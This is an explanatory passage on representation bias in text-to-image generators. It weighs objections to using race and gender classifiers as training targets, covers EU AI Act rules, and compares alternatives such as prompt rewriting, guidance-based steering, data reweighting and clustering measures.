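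## Objections to defining identity by classifier

The classifier determines which generated people count as women, men, Black or White, whatever mix a developer aims for. Some critics think software shouldn't classify people by race or gender at all, however accurate it becomes. Most of them were writing about software that labels photographs of real people, and not all of their arguments apply to generated images.

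### Whether a face shows a person's gender

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, attacks automatic gender recognition, the use of software to infer gender from pictures. In outline, the argument is:

1. A person's gender depends on that person's self-knowledge, not on what other people assign.
2. Gender recognition software assigns a gender from appearance, without asking.
3. The software therefore doesn't recognise gender but imposes one.

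Keyes concludes that designers should avoid the technology altogether. Transgender people, whose gender differs from the one they were assigned at birth, face the greatest risk. Some are non-binary, meaning neither "woman" nor "man" fits them well.

Keyes read 58 papers, published by seven leading journals and conferences between 1995 and 2017, to find out how developers understand gender. Of these papers, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as a matter of physical features. One research team suspected that a picture tagged as female showed "a man in a wig" and did not consider that the person might be transgender.

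The survey shows what researchers assumed but does not measure how well products worked. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial image-analysis services and tested five of them on 2,450 Instagram photos of people who had stated their gender. The services did consistently worse on transgender people, and none could classify non-binary genders. Better training data could reduce the errors on transgender people, but the services will be unable to classify non-binary genders as long as their only possible answers are "male" and "female". Two systems also gave different genders for Scheuerman, who is a man, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019).

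Keyes argues that adding transgender people to the training data would not solve the problem. Some developers had already done this and succeeded in a technical sense, but their software still assigned genders to people without their consent. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms".

A defender of classifier training can reply that a generated person has no self-knowledge for the software to override and cannot suffer the harms Keyes describes, such as a security alarm when a transgender woman enters a women's bathroom. Abdel Magid and colleagues treat labels on synthetic people only as approximations of how those people appear to others. Such approximations are enough for a developer who wants more generated engineers to look like women to viewers.

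This reply defeats the argument as Keyes states it, but training still affects what real viewers see. A generated woman counts toward the target only if the classifier labels her a woman, so training can tie the word "woman" to the looks that most readily get that label. A real woman with cropped hair and a strong jaw may then see fewer generated women who look like her, although no software has ever labelled her.

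The loss that Shen and colleagues use for gender shows how this can happen, because it gives a target to all but the middle four of 24 faces. Suppose a batch has four women, 19 men and one androgynous face with a score of 0.5. The androgynous face ranks fifth, after the women, so its target is "woman" and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training then pushes it toward a more typically female look. In a batch of 11 women, 11 men and two androgynous faces, the androgynous pair falls in the middle four and gets no target. Androgynous faces therefore go without a target only when the numbers of women and men are already close.

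#### Why a third category is hard to add

A reward with two gender categories can't train a model to depict non-binary people. Shen and colleagues say they used two categories because non-binary identities are difficult to represent visually and public datasets are lacking. More data would solve only part of the problem, because non-binary people have no common appearance. A classifier with a third output would probably learn a stereotype, such as an androgynous face with dyed hair, and a model trained with that classifier would reproduce it.

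Keyes shows how a two-category tool can limit what its users consider. An architect who installs gender recognition at bathroom doors is unlikely to plan a room that the system can't handle. Keyes also found 12 studies of human–computer interaction, mostly about social networks, that used such software. None of them mentioned transgender people or suggested that gender might be more complicated than two categories.

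Developers can at least check for damage by generating pictures before and after training from prompts that explicitly ask for a non-binary person. If the later pictures look more conventionally male or female, training on the two categories has changed how the generator responds to such requests.

Scheuerman and colleagues would like companies to replace gender labels with specific ones such as "long hair" or "make-up". These labels make sense for describing photographs because they imply less about a person. But they would be a poor substitute for gender as a target, because a developer who rewarded long hair to get more women would be writing a stereotype into the reward.

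### Whether race is visible at all

The objection about race doesn't depend on self-knowledge:

1. Racial groups are positions in a social order, which institutions and everyday treatment create and maintain.
2. A classifier receives only pixels, and these contain no record of how anyone has been treated.
3. The classifier therefore measures how closely a face resembles faces that people have placed in a category. Calling the result "race" presents a social status as a physical trait.

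In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues criticise research that treats race as a fixed attribute of an individual. They point out that "race" can refer to how people identify, which box they tick on a form, how others see them or what ancestry they have. These can differ for the same person, so researchers should explain which one they are measuring and why.

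Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes (2019), in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning*, describe American racial categories as unequal ranks. They argue that a system has to use these categories to detect racial inequality, but that using them helps to keep them in place. They propose that an algorithm first look for patterns of social segregation without using racial labels, and that designers then correct for those patterns. This method would be difficult to apply to generated people, who have no neighbourhood, school or social network.

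In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a related argument about sex. Some fairness methods imagine changing a person's sex while everything else stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats social roles and expectations as mere effects of sex, when they partly make up what it means to be a woman or a man. One can argue the same about race.

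Shen and colleagues' content loss encourages this kind of swap in image training. It favours keeping the original engineer, workshop and clothing, with a different face. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the result may be a scene built around a man with a woman's face added. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on faces may neglect characteristics outside the face.

#### Why measure perceived race anyway

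Viewers assign race to the people in pictures. A schoolchild who gets six white lawyers in a row can notice the pattern without knowing anything about their ancestry. This kind of inequality consists of how people appear, so a measure of appearance is the right way to detect it. Hanna and colleagues' distinctions are compatible with this, since they list how others see a person as one of the meanings of race.

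The objection is therefore convincing as a limit on what developers may claim. They can say that a generator now shows more people whom viewers see as Black, but not that it represents Black people fairly, which would also depend on what the people in the images are doing, how varied they look and who decided how to portray them. Onoda and colleagues respect this limit when they write that they optimize coverage of perceived categories, "not fairness in a broader social sense".

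#### Whose perception, and in which country

The term "perceived race" doesn't specify who does the perceiving. For FairFace, the perceivers were a few online workers, who chose from categories adapted from the US census. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the perception in their own audit is "from the models in the pipeline". They considered using skin tone instead of race labels, but their skin tone estimates varied with the lighting and didn't account for features such as hair texture.

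In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) urge the creators of face databases to discuss the history of their racial and gender categories and their own position in applying them. Someone choosing a classifier could then judge whether its categories suit the intended viewers.

Racial categories can differ by country. Brazil's census uses White, Black, Yellow, Indigenous and *parda*, which roughly means brown or mixed. About 45% of Brazilians chose *parda* in 2022, more than any other category. The five categories used by Onoda and colleagues include no equivalent of *parda*, and their "Latino" category would do little to distinguish one Brazilian from another. A generator could therefore produce equal shares of each category on an American list, and its images could still look badly unbalanced to Brazilian viewers.

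South Asia poses a similar problem. Onoda and colleagues define their "Indian" category partly by the description "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". This is consistent, because they say the category means South Asian, but viewers in Dhaka may not accept the label. A developer with users in several countries should have people in each country label the same pictures, and may find that no single mix looks balanced everywhere.

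#### People of mixed race

Faces that look racially mixed cause problems for the same reason as androgynous ones. Suppose a classifier gives a face 0.48 for Black, 0.46 for White and the rest to other groups. A method that counts labels counts the face as Black, and a tiny change could make it count as White. The loss used by Shen and colleagues may give the face the target "Black". Training then pushes the 0.48 toward 1 and makes the face look less mixed. They acknowledge that their method doesn't serve people of mixed racial backgrounds well.

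Onoda and colleagues suggest adding Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people as further categories if reliable scores for them become available. This seems feasible for Middle Eastern faces, which FairFace already labels. "Multiracial" is harder because it covers people with very different combinations of ancestry, many of whom others perceive as belonging to a single group. Adding categories also means that Onoda and colleagues' method needs more pictures per prompt.

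### Whether training is worse than auditing

One can think these categories good enough for audits and still object to using them in training. Crude categories make an audit crude, but the audit only describes pictures that already exist, and readers can reject it or repeat the count with better categories. When the same categories define a training reward, they help determine which pictures the generator makes. Everyone who uses the generator then sees people selected to fit the categories, usually without knowing that the categories exist.

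The developers' own ethics statements and discussions of limitations offer a way to test this claim.

| Work | What the classifier does | People the researchers say it omits, merges or serves poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | guides training | non-binary people, people of mixed race and people with atypical facial features |
| Chen and colleagues | guides training and labels the results | Middle Eastern and Latino people, merged as "Others" |
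| Onoda and colleagues | guides training and labels the results | non-binary, multiracial, Indigenous and Middle Eastern people |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | labels pictures in an audit | no particular group, but they warn of "exclusionary assumptions" |

Shen and colleagues come closest to conceding the point. They describe deciding what visually represents a group as a fundamental challenge, and they acknowledge that their method uses classifiers to "define these groups". They consider relying instead on how the generator already represents each group, but doubt that this would be free of stereotypes. They conclude that no completely satisfactory solution exists.

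The statement by Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with what they did. They describe their classifier, SpaFreq, as used "exclusively as group-level auditing tools", yet SpaFreq also supplies the reward for Fair-GRPO, their training method. The wording is more understandable in context, because they are contrasting group statistics with the profiling of individuals, and they say in the next sentence that Fair-GRPO adjusts a generator's outputs. But "auditing" does not cover supplying a training reward, which is the use that most needs an ethical defence.

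Another defense of Fair-GRPO is that it works on whole distributions instead of making decisions about any single person. This is true in the sense that no real person is involved. During training, however, the classifier labels each generated face separately, and that label determines whether the image earns a positive or negative reward.

Chen and colleagues warn that merging the two groups in the "Others" category may hide biases against either one. Merging them loses information in an audit, but when the category is used as a training reward, one of the groups can disappear from the model's outputs without lowering the reward.

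Onoda and colleagues describe their method more directly, acknowledging in their ethics section that it "optimizes the outputs of automatic classifiers" and giving this as their reason for checking how reliable the classifiers are. Those checks address only accuracy, and a classifier could agree perfectly with its annotators and still have no category for a non-binary or Indigenous person.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used their labels only to count how pictures changed, but they too warn that automated classification can reinforce the idea that race and gender are fixed, visible essences. Auditing therefore carries some of the same risk. Mistaken labels in an audit affect the published percentages, and when labels are used as a reward, mistakes also affect the generator.

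Two considerations weaken the objection. The original generator has already learned associations with words such as "woman" and "engineer" from pictures and captions, and those remain if it isn't trained further. Audits can also shape generators indirectly. Chen and colleagues offer their bias index as a standard benchmark, and a company that wants a good score has a reason to adopt the index's categories, whether or not it uses Fair-GRPO.

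These objections still make a good argument for a stricter standard for training with a classifier than for auditing with one. An audit that mislabels 10% of faces can still show that a generator almost never draws a Black engineer. Training with the same classifier can push the generator toward the classifier's mistakes and repeat them for every user. Before training, a developer should be able to explain who chose the categories and whom they leave out, and after training, what happened to pictures of those people.

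### Tools that also work on real people

The fourth objection is that the classifier may be used outside the project. A classifier that labels generated faces can usually label photographs of real people too, so once a developer releases it, others can use it on customers, job applicants or protesters. A project meant to make pictures more inclusive may thus contribute to the kind of surveillance that Keyes opposes.

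Keyes found proposals for such uses in the research literature. Some papers suggested alerting an operator when software detects someone of the "wrong" gender in a bathroom. Another described a billboard that would show cars to men and dresses to women. Several proposed counting the women who enter a shop, but none proposed counting the men.

A developer who uses FairFace or CLIP to retrain an image generator can argue that this adds little to the danger, because both tools were public before anyone used them this way. The argument is fairly strong for Onoda and colleagues, who adapted CLIP by writing descriptions of each category, but weaker for a group that builds and releases a new classifier.

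Chen and colleagues built a classifier and trained it mostly on photographs of real people. They also tested it on real photographs to see whether it works beyond synthetic images. This is sensible scientific practice, but a potential misuser can learn from the results how well the classifier works on people. They acknowledge the risk of misuse and say that they will restrict everything they release to research. With a licence, they would have grounds to object to other uses, but they couldn't stop someone from running the software in private.

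A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the classifier private and releasing only the trained generator, but then outsiders couldn't check the labels or repeat the experiment. Giving researchers controlled access would be a reasonable compromise, though it takes more work than posting the files online.

#### Consent to the training photographs

Even a classifier used only in research may depend on photographs of people who didn't agree to be used as examples of a race or gender. If using a face this way requires consent, the lack of it is an objection to the classifier and to any generator trained with it. Permission to copy a photograph doesn't establish this consent, because it usually comes from the photographer, who may not be the person in the picture.

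In their ethics statement, Chen and colleagues promise that any dataset with demographic labels will comply with the relevant consent and privacy requirements, but they don't say whether the people pictured agreed. They collected some of the portraits themselves, so the question applies to their own data as well as other people's.

Critics who test gender classifiers for harm may need some of the same data as the people who build them. To show how commercial services treat transgender people, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker collected photos of their faces from Instagram. They describe steps to limit the misuse of these photos when sending them to cloud services.

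Photographs of volunteers are a better source. Abdel Magid and colleagues used the Chicago Face Database, whose participants sat for research photographs. Such collections are small, with about 600 people in the main Chicago set, but a method that only needs an average for each group can work with far fewer pictures than one that trains a new network. The averages may still describe atypical members of a group poorly.

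### How companies responded

Large companies have withdrawn some products that infer gender from photographs. In February 2020, Google changed its Cloud Vision service to label people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman", on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender.

Microsoft went further on 21 June 2022, when it announced that its Face service would no longer infer emotional states or attributes including gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft warned that such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept the capabilities for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

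Microsoft's list includes hair and makeup, the kind of label Scheuerman and colleagues had proposed to replace gender. A description that seems harmless on its own can still help someone guess a person's gender or treat people differently.

These withdrawals support the objection that gender classification is risky when used on real people, but they provide little evidence about its use on generated people. Developers can still train an image generator with FairFace and CLIP, which remain available.

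### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of racial classification. Article 5(1)(g) covers systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to deduce or infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may not sell such systems, put them into service for this purpose or use them. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

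The article makes an exception for "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", such as collections of images, and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, labelling can help ensure that a dataset represents demographic groups equally. A developer who labels photographs by race to train or test a classifier may therefore qualify if the photographs were lawfully acquired. This condition raises the question of consent again, because European data protection law also applies to photographs of identifiable people.

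Generated faces appear to fall outside the ban. "Natural persons" means living human beings, and the Act defines biometric data as personal data about such a person's characteristics. A face that belongs to no real person fits neither definition. The ban could apply if a user requested a picture of a named person, or if the generator reproduced a recognisable face from its training data.

The Act therefore seems to allow using a classifier to score the race of 16 invented underwriters, but it prohibits using the same classifier to infer the race of 16 real job applicants. Its exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research may protect a laboratory. Its separate exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited practices.

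The ban doesn't cover software that labels a real person as a woman or a man, because gender is not on the prohibited list and "sex life or sexual orientation" refers to something else. But the Act treats biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties take effect later than the ban. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU law, so gender classification of real people is probably high-risk. European law treats inferring race from a face as more serious than inferring gender, although Keyes's objection to gender recognition is just as fundamental.

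## Methods that do not use the classifier as a training target

Developers can change who appears in generated pictures without using a classifier's labels as a reward. They can add words to the prompt, steer each picture while the generator makes it, or train on different pictures. The methods companies have documented are mostly changes to prompts and training data, while the steering methods for race and gender come from research. Most of these methods still use race and gender categories, for example as words in a prompt, labels on training pictures or the measure of success.

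### Adding words to the prompt

A program can add race and gender to a prompt before the generator receives it, for example by changing "a doctor" to "a doctor, a South Asian woman". This does not change the generator's weights or require classifying faces.

#### OpenAI's changes to DALL·E

In July 2022, OpenAI changed its image generator DALL·E 2 so that pictures of people would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change applied to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after the change, but a twelvefold rise means the earlier rate was at most about 8%.

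OpenAI also didn't explain how the change worked. Users suspected that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts, because some who asked for a person holding a sign got signs that read "black" or "female". NBC News' *No quick fix* reported complaints that the updated generator followed prompts less accurately, including one from Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed. These complaints were based on individual impressions rather than a controlled comparison.

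OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the method for the next generator in more detail. When someone asked ChatGPT for a picture, the language model GPT-4 wrote a longer prompt and sent it to DALL·E 3. An early trial with more than 100,000 requests had produced pictures of mostly white, young and female people. OpenAI then tuned GPT-4's instructions so that it would describe more varied people when the user had not specified appearance.

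OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 added race and gender to the right prompts, and in what proportions. The test needs no face classifier because the categories appear as words in the prompt. But it measures only the prompt's wording, and the image may not match. In one example, a prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt described him as Asian, DALL·E 3 tended to make the violinist look Asian too. The word "African" did not affect the violinist in the same way.

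OpenAI also tried having a second language model revise GPT-4's prompt. The scores below combine several tests of how closely the prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines, and are meaningful only relative to each other.

| GPT-4's instructions | No second revision | Revised by GPT-4 | Revised by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

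OpenAI initially released the version that scored 64.0, giving up about four-fifths of the improvement it had measured, partly because a second revision would have slowed the system down.

OpenAI acknowledges that prompt rewriting can change what the user meant and carry its own biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that should have had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. A rewriter that specified varied races in every prompt could also repeat the historical inaccuracies of the Gemini episode.

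#### Using the viewer's location

The added description can depend on where the user is. In slides about its image generators, Adobe (2024) lists two measures against bias: more variety when the system processes a prompt, and different strategies for different regions. Its Firefly generator chooses the likely ethnicity of the people it shows based on the user's location, unless the prompt specifies an ethnicity.

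Defaulting to the local ethnicity can make the pictures less varied. In *Bias in human images prompt*, a February 2024 bug report, an Adobe employee logged in from Singapore complained that Firefly did this and offered no multi-ethnic option. A local default works much like a national target, but the user may not know that it exists.

#### Choosing attributes with a language model

*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) replaces a fixed list of attributes with one that a language model generates for each prompt. For "a computer programmer", the model might list gender, with the values male, female and non-binary. For each picture, the program draws one value at random and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

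The draw follows this formula:

p(z | y) = exp(s(y, z) / T) / Σ_z' exp(s(y, z') / T)

Here y is the prompt, z is a possible value, and s is a score for how well they match. The temperature T controls how evenly the program chooses among the values. When T is very high, all values are nearly equally likely.

Developers can also base the scores on employment statistics by setting s to the logarithm of each group's share. Suppose 90% of the people in an occupation are men and 10% are women. At a temperature of 1, the program requests men 90% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the shares, which gives 75% men and 25% women. Raising the temperature further moves the mix toward 50/50, so developers can choose any mix between the statistics and equal shares.

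Sakurai and Sato tested the method with user studies and statistical comparisons of the pictures' visual features. They report less bias and more varied pictures, with no loss of quality. The language model also suggested attributes for prompts that mention no people, such as "a small house on a mountain top".

Unlike training against a classifier with two genders, FairT2I can target non-binary people by specifying them in the prompt. The images may still be stereotyped, because what "non-binary" looks like depends on the generator. The attributes and their values also come from the language model, which may leave some groups out.

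### Steering a picture while the generator makes it

Some methods leave the user's prompt unchanged and alter the calculation during generation. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called Fair Diffusion. The program looks up words from the prompt, such as "firefighter", in a table of concepts known to produce skewed pictures. For each match, the table supplies extra descriptions, such as "female person" and "male person", and the program randomly chooses which to encourage and which to suppress.

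At every denoising step, the network makes separate estimates of the noise: one without any text, one for the prompt and one for each extra description. In simplified form, the program combines them as

ε = ε_0 + w · (ε_p − ε_0) + Σ_i s_i · (ε_i − ε_0)

ε_0 is the estimate without text, ε_p is the estimate for the prompt, and w sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt. ε_i is the estimate for an extra description. Its strength s_i is positive if the program encourages that description and negative if it suppresses it. A fair coin gives each gender an equal chance, and a weighted coin can aim for any other mix.

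Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations. They considered an occupation fair if the share of women was between 46% and 54%. The method moved the typical share toward that range for both male- and female-dominated occupations. They used a classifier to measure these shares but not to guide image generation. However, the user has to maintain the table, and the method doesn't correct occupations missing from it.

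#### FairImagen and Weak Guidance

FairImagen, which Zihao Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the list of numbers that represents the prompt. It looks for the directions in which those numbers differ between demographic groups and removes much of the demographic information, with the aim of keeping the rest of the prompt's meaning. The developer still has to choose which groups the method separates.

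Eunji Kim and colleagues introduced Weak Guidance the same year. They found that starting noise that leads to rarely shown groups clusters together, and their method gently steers generation toward those regions without further training.

Onoda and colleagues tested both methods on the same 200 occupations as their own method, MultiMaxPO.

| Generator or method | Fairness Score for race (FairFace) | Match with prompt (CLIP) | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
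|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.494 | 0.222 | 0.784 | 5.42 |
| FairImagen | 0.516 | 0.152 | 0.731 | 5.42 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.156 | 0.733 | 5.51 |

Weak Guidance greatly improved racial balance, while FairImagen barely changed it. Both methods reduced the match between picture and prompt by about 30%. The aesthetic score did not fall, so the pictures may have been just as attractive but less recognisable as the requested occupation.

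Attributing the drop to the change in who appears doesn't fit these results, even though Abdel Magid and colleagues found that CLIP tends to give lower scores to pictures of Black people. FairImagen hardly changed the racial mix and still had the larger drop, and MultiMaxPO changed the mix more than either method without lowering the match.

The comparison is somewhat harsh because Onoda and colleagues used the settings that gave each method its highest Fairness Score. Weaker settings might preserve more of the prompt but would correct less of the imbalance.

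#### Steering in a product

OpenAI has used a related technique in DALL·E 3 to reduce unwanted sexual content. If a classifier detects such content in a finished picture, the system submits the prompt again and uses the classifier to steer the new picture away from it. OpenAI reports that the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7% on prompts designed to provoke them. The company doesn't describe using this technique for race or gender. If OpenAI used it that way, the classifier's mistakes could affect each picture, but they would not become part of the generator's weights.

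### Changing the training pictures

A developer can also retrain the generator on a balanced set of pictures. The generator is then trained to reproduce those pictures, and no classifier scores its output. But its output may still be skewed. When Friedrich and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's output with 1.8 million pictures from its training collection, the generator exaggerated the gender skew in 56% of occupations, matched it in 22% and reduced it in 22%.

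#### Correcting a filter

OpenAI used a safety filter to remove sexual and violent images from DALL·E 2's training data, then had to adjust the data because the filter had skewed it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more men and fewer women than models trained on the full data.

To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had removed most often. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one, then used the answer to set the weight:

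weight = P(full | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the filter removed 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of the pictures of men, the remaining pictures would need weights of about 1.16 and 1.06 to restore the original balance. This classifier doesn't need race or gender categories, because it learns only what the filter tends to remove.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, filtering had changed the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Reweighting reduced these changes to about 1% in either direction. It reversed only the filter's effect and did not correct any skew in the full collection. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also made its broad filters less strict, partly to avoid removing so many pictures of women.

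#### Runway's synthetic pictures

*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* describes how Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) retrained image generators on generated pictures at Runway, a company that makes image and video tools. They combined 57 ethnicities, 170 occupations, three age groups and three genders with different clothes, locations and camera distances. GPT-3.5 expanded the combinations into about 89,000 detailed prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL produced one picture for each.

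The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL on the results, trying captions with and without the ethnicity and gender words. To test the models, they generated ten pictures for each of 340 prompts that mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender.

The published improvements of 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender refer to ratios, which the researchers call disparate impact:

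DI = P(less common group) / P(more common group)

If a generator depicts 20% dark-skinned and 80% light-skinned people, the ratio is 0.25. Esposito and colleagues treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias.

| Generator and training captions | Light / medium / dark skin | Women | Dark-to-light ratio | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 81% / 2% / 18% | 31% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
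| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ethnicity and gender in captions | 57% / 12% / 32% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, neither in captions | 61% / 21% / 18% | 61% | 0.29 | 1.57 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, original | 91% / 1% / 8% | 32% | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, ethnicity and gender in captions | 85% / 2% / 14% | 31% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, neither in captions | 74% / 14% / 12% | 38% | 0.16 | 0.61 |

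The 150% figure is the increase in the ratio of dark-skinned to light-skinned people, from 0.22 to 0.55. The share of dark-skinned people rose much less, from 18% to 32%, and the new ratio is still below the 0.8 needed to pass the researchers' test. The 97.7% figure is the increase in the ratio of women to men, from 0.45 to 0.89, which does pass the test. The share of women rose from 31% to 47%.

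The ratio can also hide an imbalance in the other direction. When the captions left out ethnicity and gender, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 61% women. Its ratio of women to men, 1.57, is well above 0.8, but its ratio of men to women is only 0.64. Reporting both ratios would show that training had replaced a skew toward men with a skew toward women.

This training did not use a classifier, but the researchers measured all the results with one, the vision-language model BLIP-2, which labelled each person's gender and skin tone. On 750 pictures that the researchers labelled by hand, BLIP-2 was right 99.9% of the time for gender but only 63.4% for skin tone. The gender result is therefore much more reliable than the skin tone result.

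In a separate experiment, the researchers also used BLIP-2's labels to build training sets with different mixes of skin tones. After training on 11,900 pictures of dark-skinned people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed dark skin in 81% of its output. Training on a balanced set of 35,600 pictures gave 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark skin, a more even split than training on all 89,000 pictures. The mix of skin tones in the training data clearly affected the output, but BLIP-2's mistakes in sorting the pictures could have affected it too.

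People compared pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with pictures from the version trained without ethnicity or gender in the captions. They preferred the new version's faces 64.1% of the time and its photorealism 55.1% of the time. How well the pictures matched the prompts hardly changed. Some of the gain in quality may have come from training an older generator on pictures from a newer one.

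Synthetic pictures can also pass on their generator's stereotypes. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL draws nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothing. Half of the clothing options in Runway's prompts were "wearing ethnic clothes", which could have strengthened such associations.

#### A separate set of weights for each group

AlDahoul and colleagues also trained on synthetic pictures for SDXL-Inc, their version of Stable Diffusion XL with an adjustable demographic mix. They generated pictures of 21 occupations for each combination of six races and two genders, and trained 12 small sets of added weights, one for each combination. For every new picture, the program picks one of these sets at random, with probabilities set by the target mix.

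A developer can therefore change the target without retraining. The method also worked for attributes that were not in the training pictures. The standard deviation of the racial shares fell from 32.2 to 2.6 percentage points for "winner" and from 27.9 to 11.0 for "terrorist".

The researchers used a classifier both to measure these results and to make faces within each race more varied. For the second purpose, they used it to assign a race to each photograph in an unlabelled collection, then trained a second model, SDXL-Div, on the labelled photographs. The average similarity between generated Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41. The classifier's labels shaped the training data, but the generator couldn't raise a score by exploiting the classifier's errors.

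### What companies disclose about representation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The company used prompts that did not specify people's appearance, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and compared the results with those from DALL·E 3.

| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
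|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East or Southeast Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave both genders in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 attempts | 52% | 85% |

The new generator was more varied by most of these measures, but the Asian share fell. More than half of the prompts still produced only one gender in 20 attempts. OpenAI reports a normalised entropy for gender of 0.27, where 1 would mean an even split. A 79/21 split has an entropy of 0.74, so OpenAI seems to have averaged the entropy of individual prompts. An entropy of 0.27 corresponds to a split of about 95/5, so users who repeat a prompt would often see much less variety than there is in the results overall.

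Pictures of groups were more balanced, with 56% men and an entropy of 0.95. It may be easier for a generator to show both men and women in one picture than to vary gender across many pictures of one person each.

OpenAI also tested for the opposite failure, in which a generator adds variety where the prompt rules it out. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", the people shown matched OpenAI's expectations 97% of the time, up from 92% with DALL·E 3. When a developer publishes both kinds of results, readers can more easily see whether more variety in ordinary pictures reduces historical accuracy.

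OpenAI didn't set a target mix, and it said that its figures did not imply a single correct one. It planned to improve representation partly by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training, and eventually to adapt pictures to the user's location. It did use classifier categories in its evaluation, for which it cites FairFace on race and the Monk scale on skin tone.

Two later system cards from OpenAI, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), do not report how often different groups appear. The Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, gives results for nine categories of policy violations, including hate and sexual content, but a generator that drew every doctor as a white man could pass all of those tests.

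Google's recent image model cards also lack figures on demographic representation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) compares the model with competitors on tasks such as drawing text and editing characters. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) includes a test of stylistic diversity, but only for pictures that aren't meant to look natural. Both refer readers to the underlying models' cards for further details. Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini 3 Pro Image mentions evaluations on representation.

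The companies may therefore still run such tests internally. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a new generator is more balanced than the last one, or which method produced the change, and have to rely on independent audits such as Balestri's.

### Measuring variety without race or gender labels

Almost every method so far needs a face classifier to show that it worked. Researchers have looked for measures that avoid assigning a race or gender to each generated face.

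#### Comparing pictures with clusters

Stable Bias (2023) first generates portraits from prompts that name many combinations of gender and ethnicity. It converts each portrait into a list of numbers and groups similar portraits into clusters. It then generates pictures of people in different occupations and assigns each picture to the nearest cluster.

Suppose one cluster contains mostly portraits from prompts for Black women, and another mostly portraits from prompts for white men. If 1% of the "engineer" pictures fall into the first cluster and 70% into the second, far more of them resemble the generator's portraits of white men than its portraits of Black women. Researchers can see this without labelling any engineer's race or gender.

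The method still depends on the categories, because the first set of prompts names them. The clusters also depend on how the generator draws each group. If it always gives Middle Eastern men beards, a clean-shaven man may end up in another cluster even if most viewers would see him as Middle Eastern. Clothing and background can affect the clusters too. A developer who wants a particular share of each group would find the results hard to use, because one cluster may mix several groups.

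#### Rewarding general visual variety

Some training methods reward pictures for differing from each other, whatever the difference is. One way to measure such variety is the Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022:

V = exp(−Σ_i λ_i · ln λ_i)

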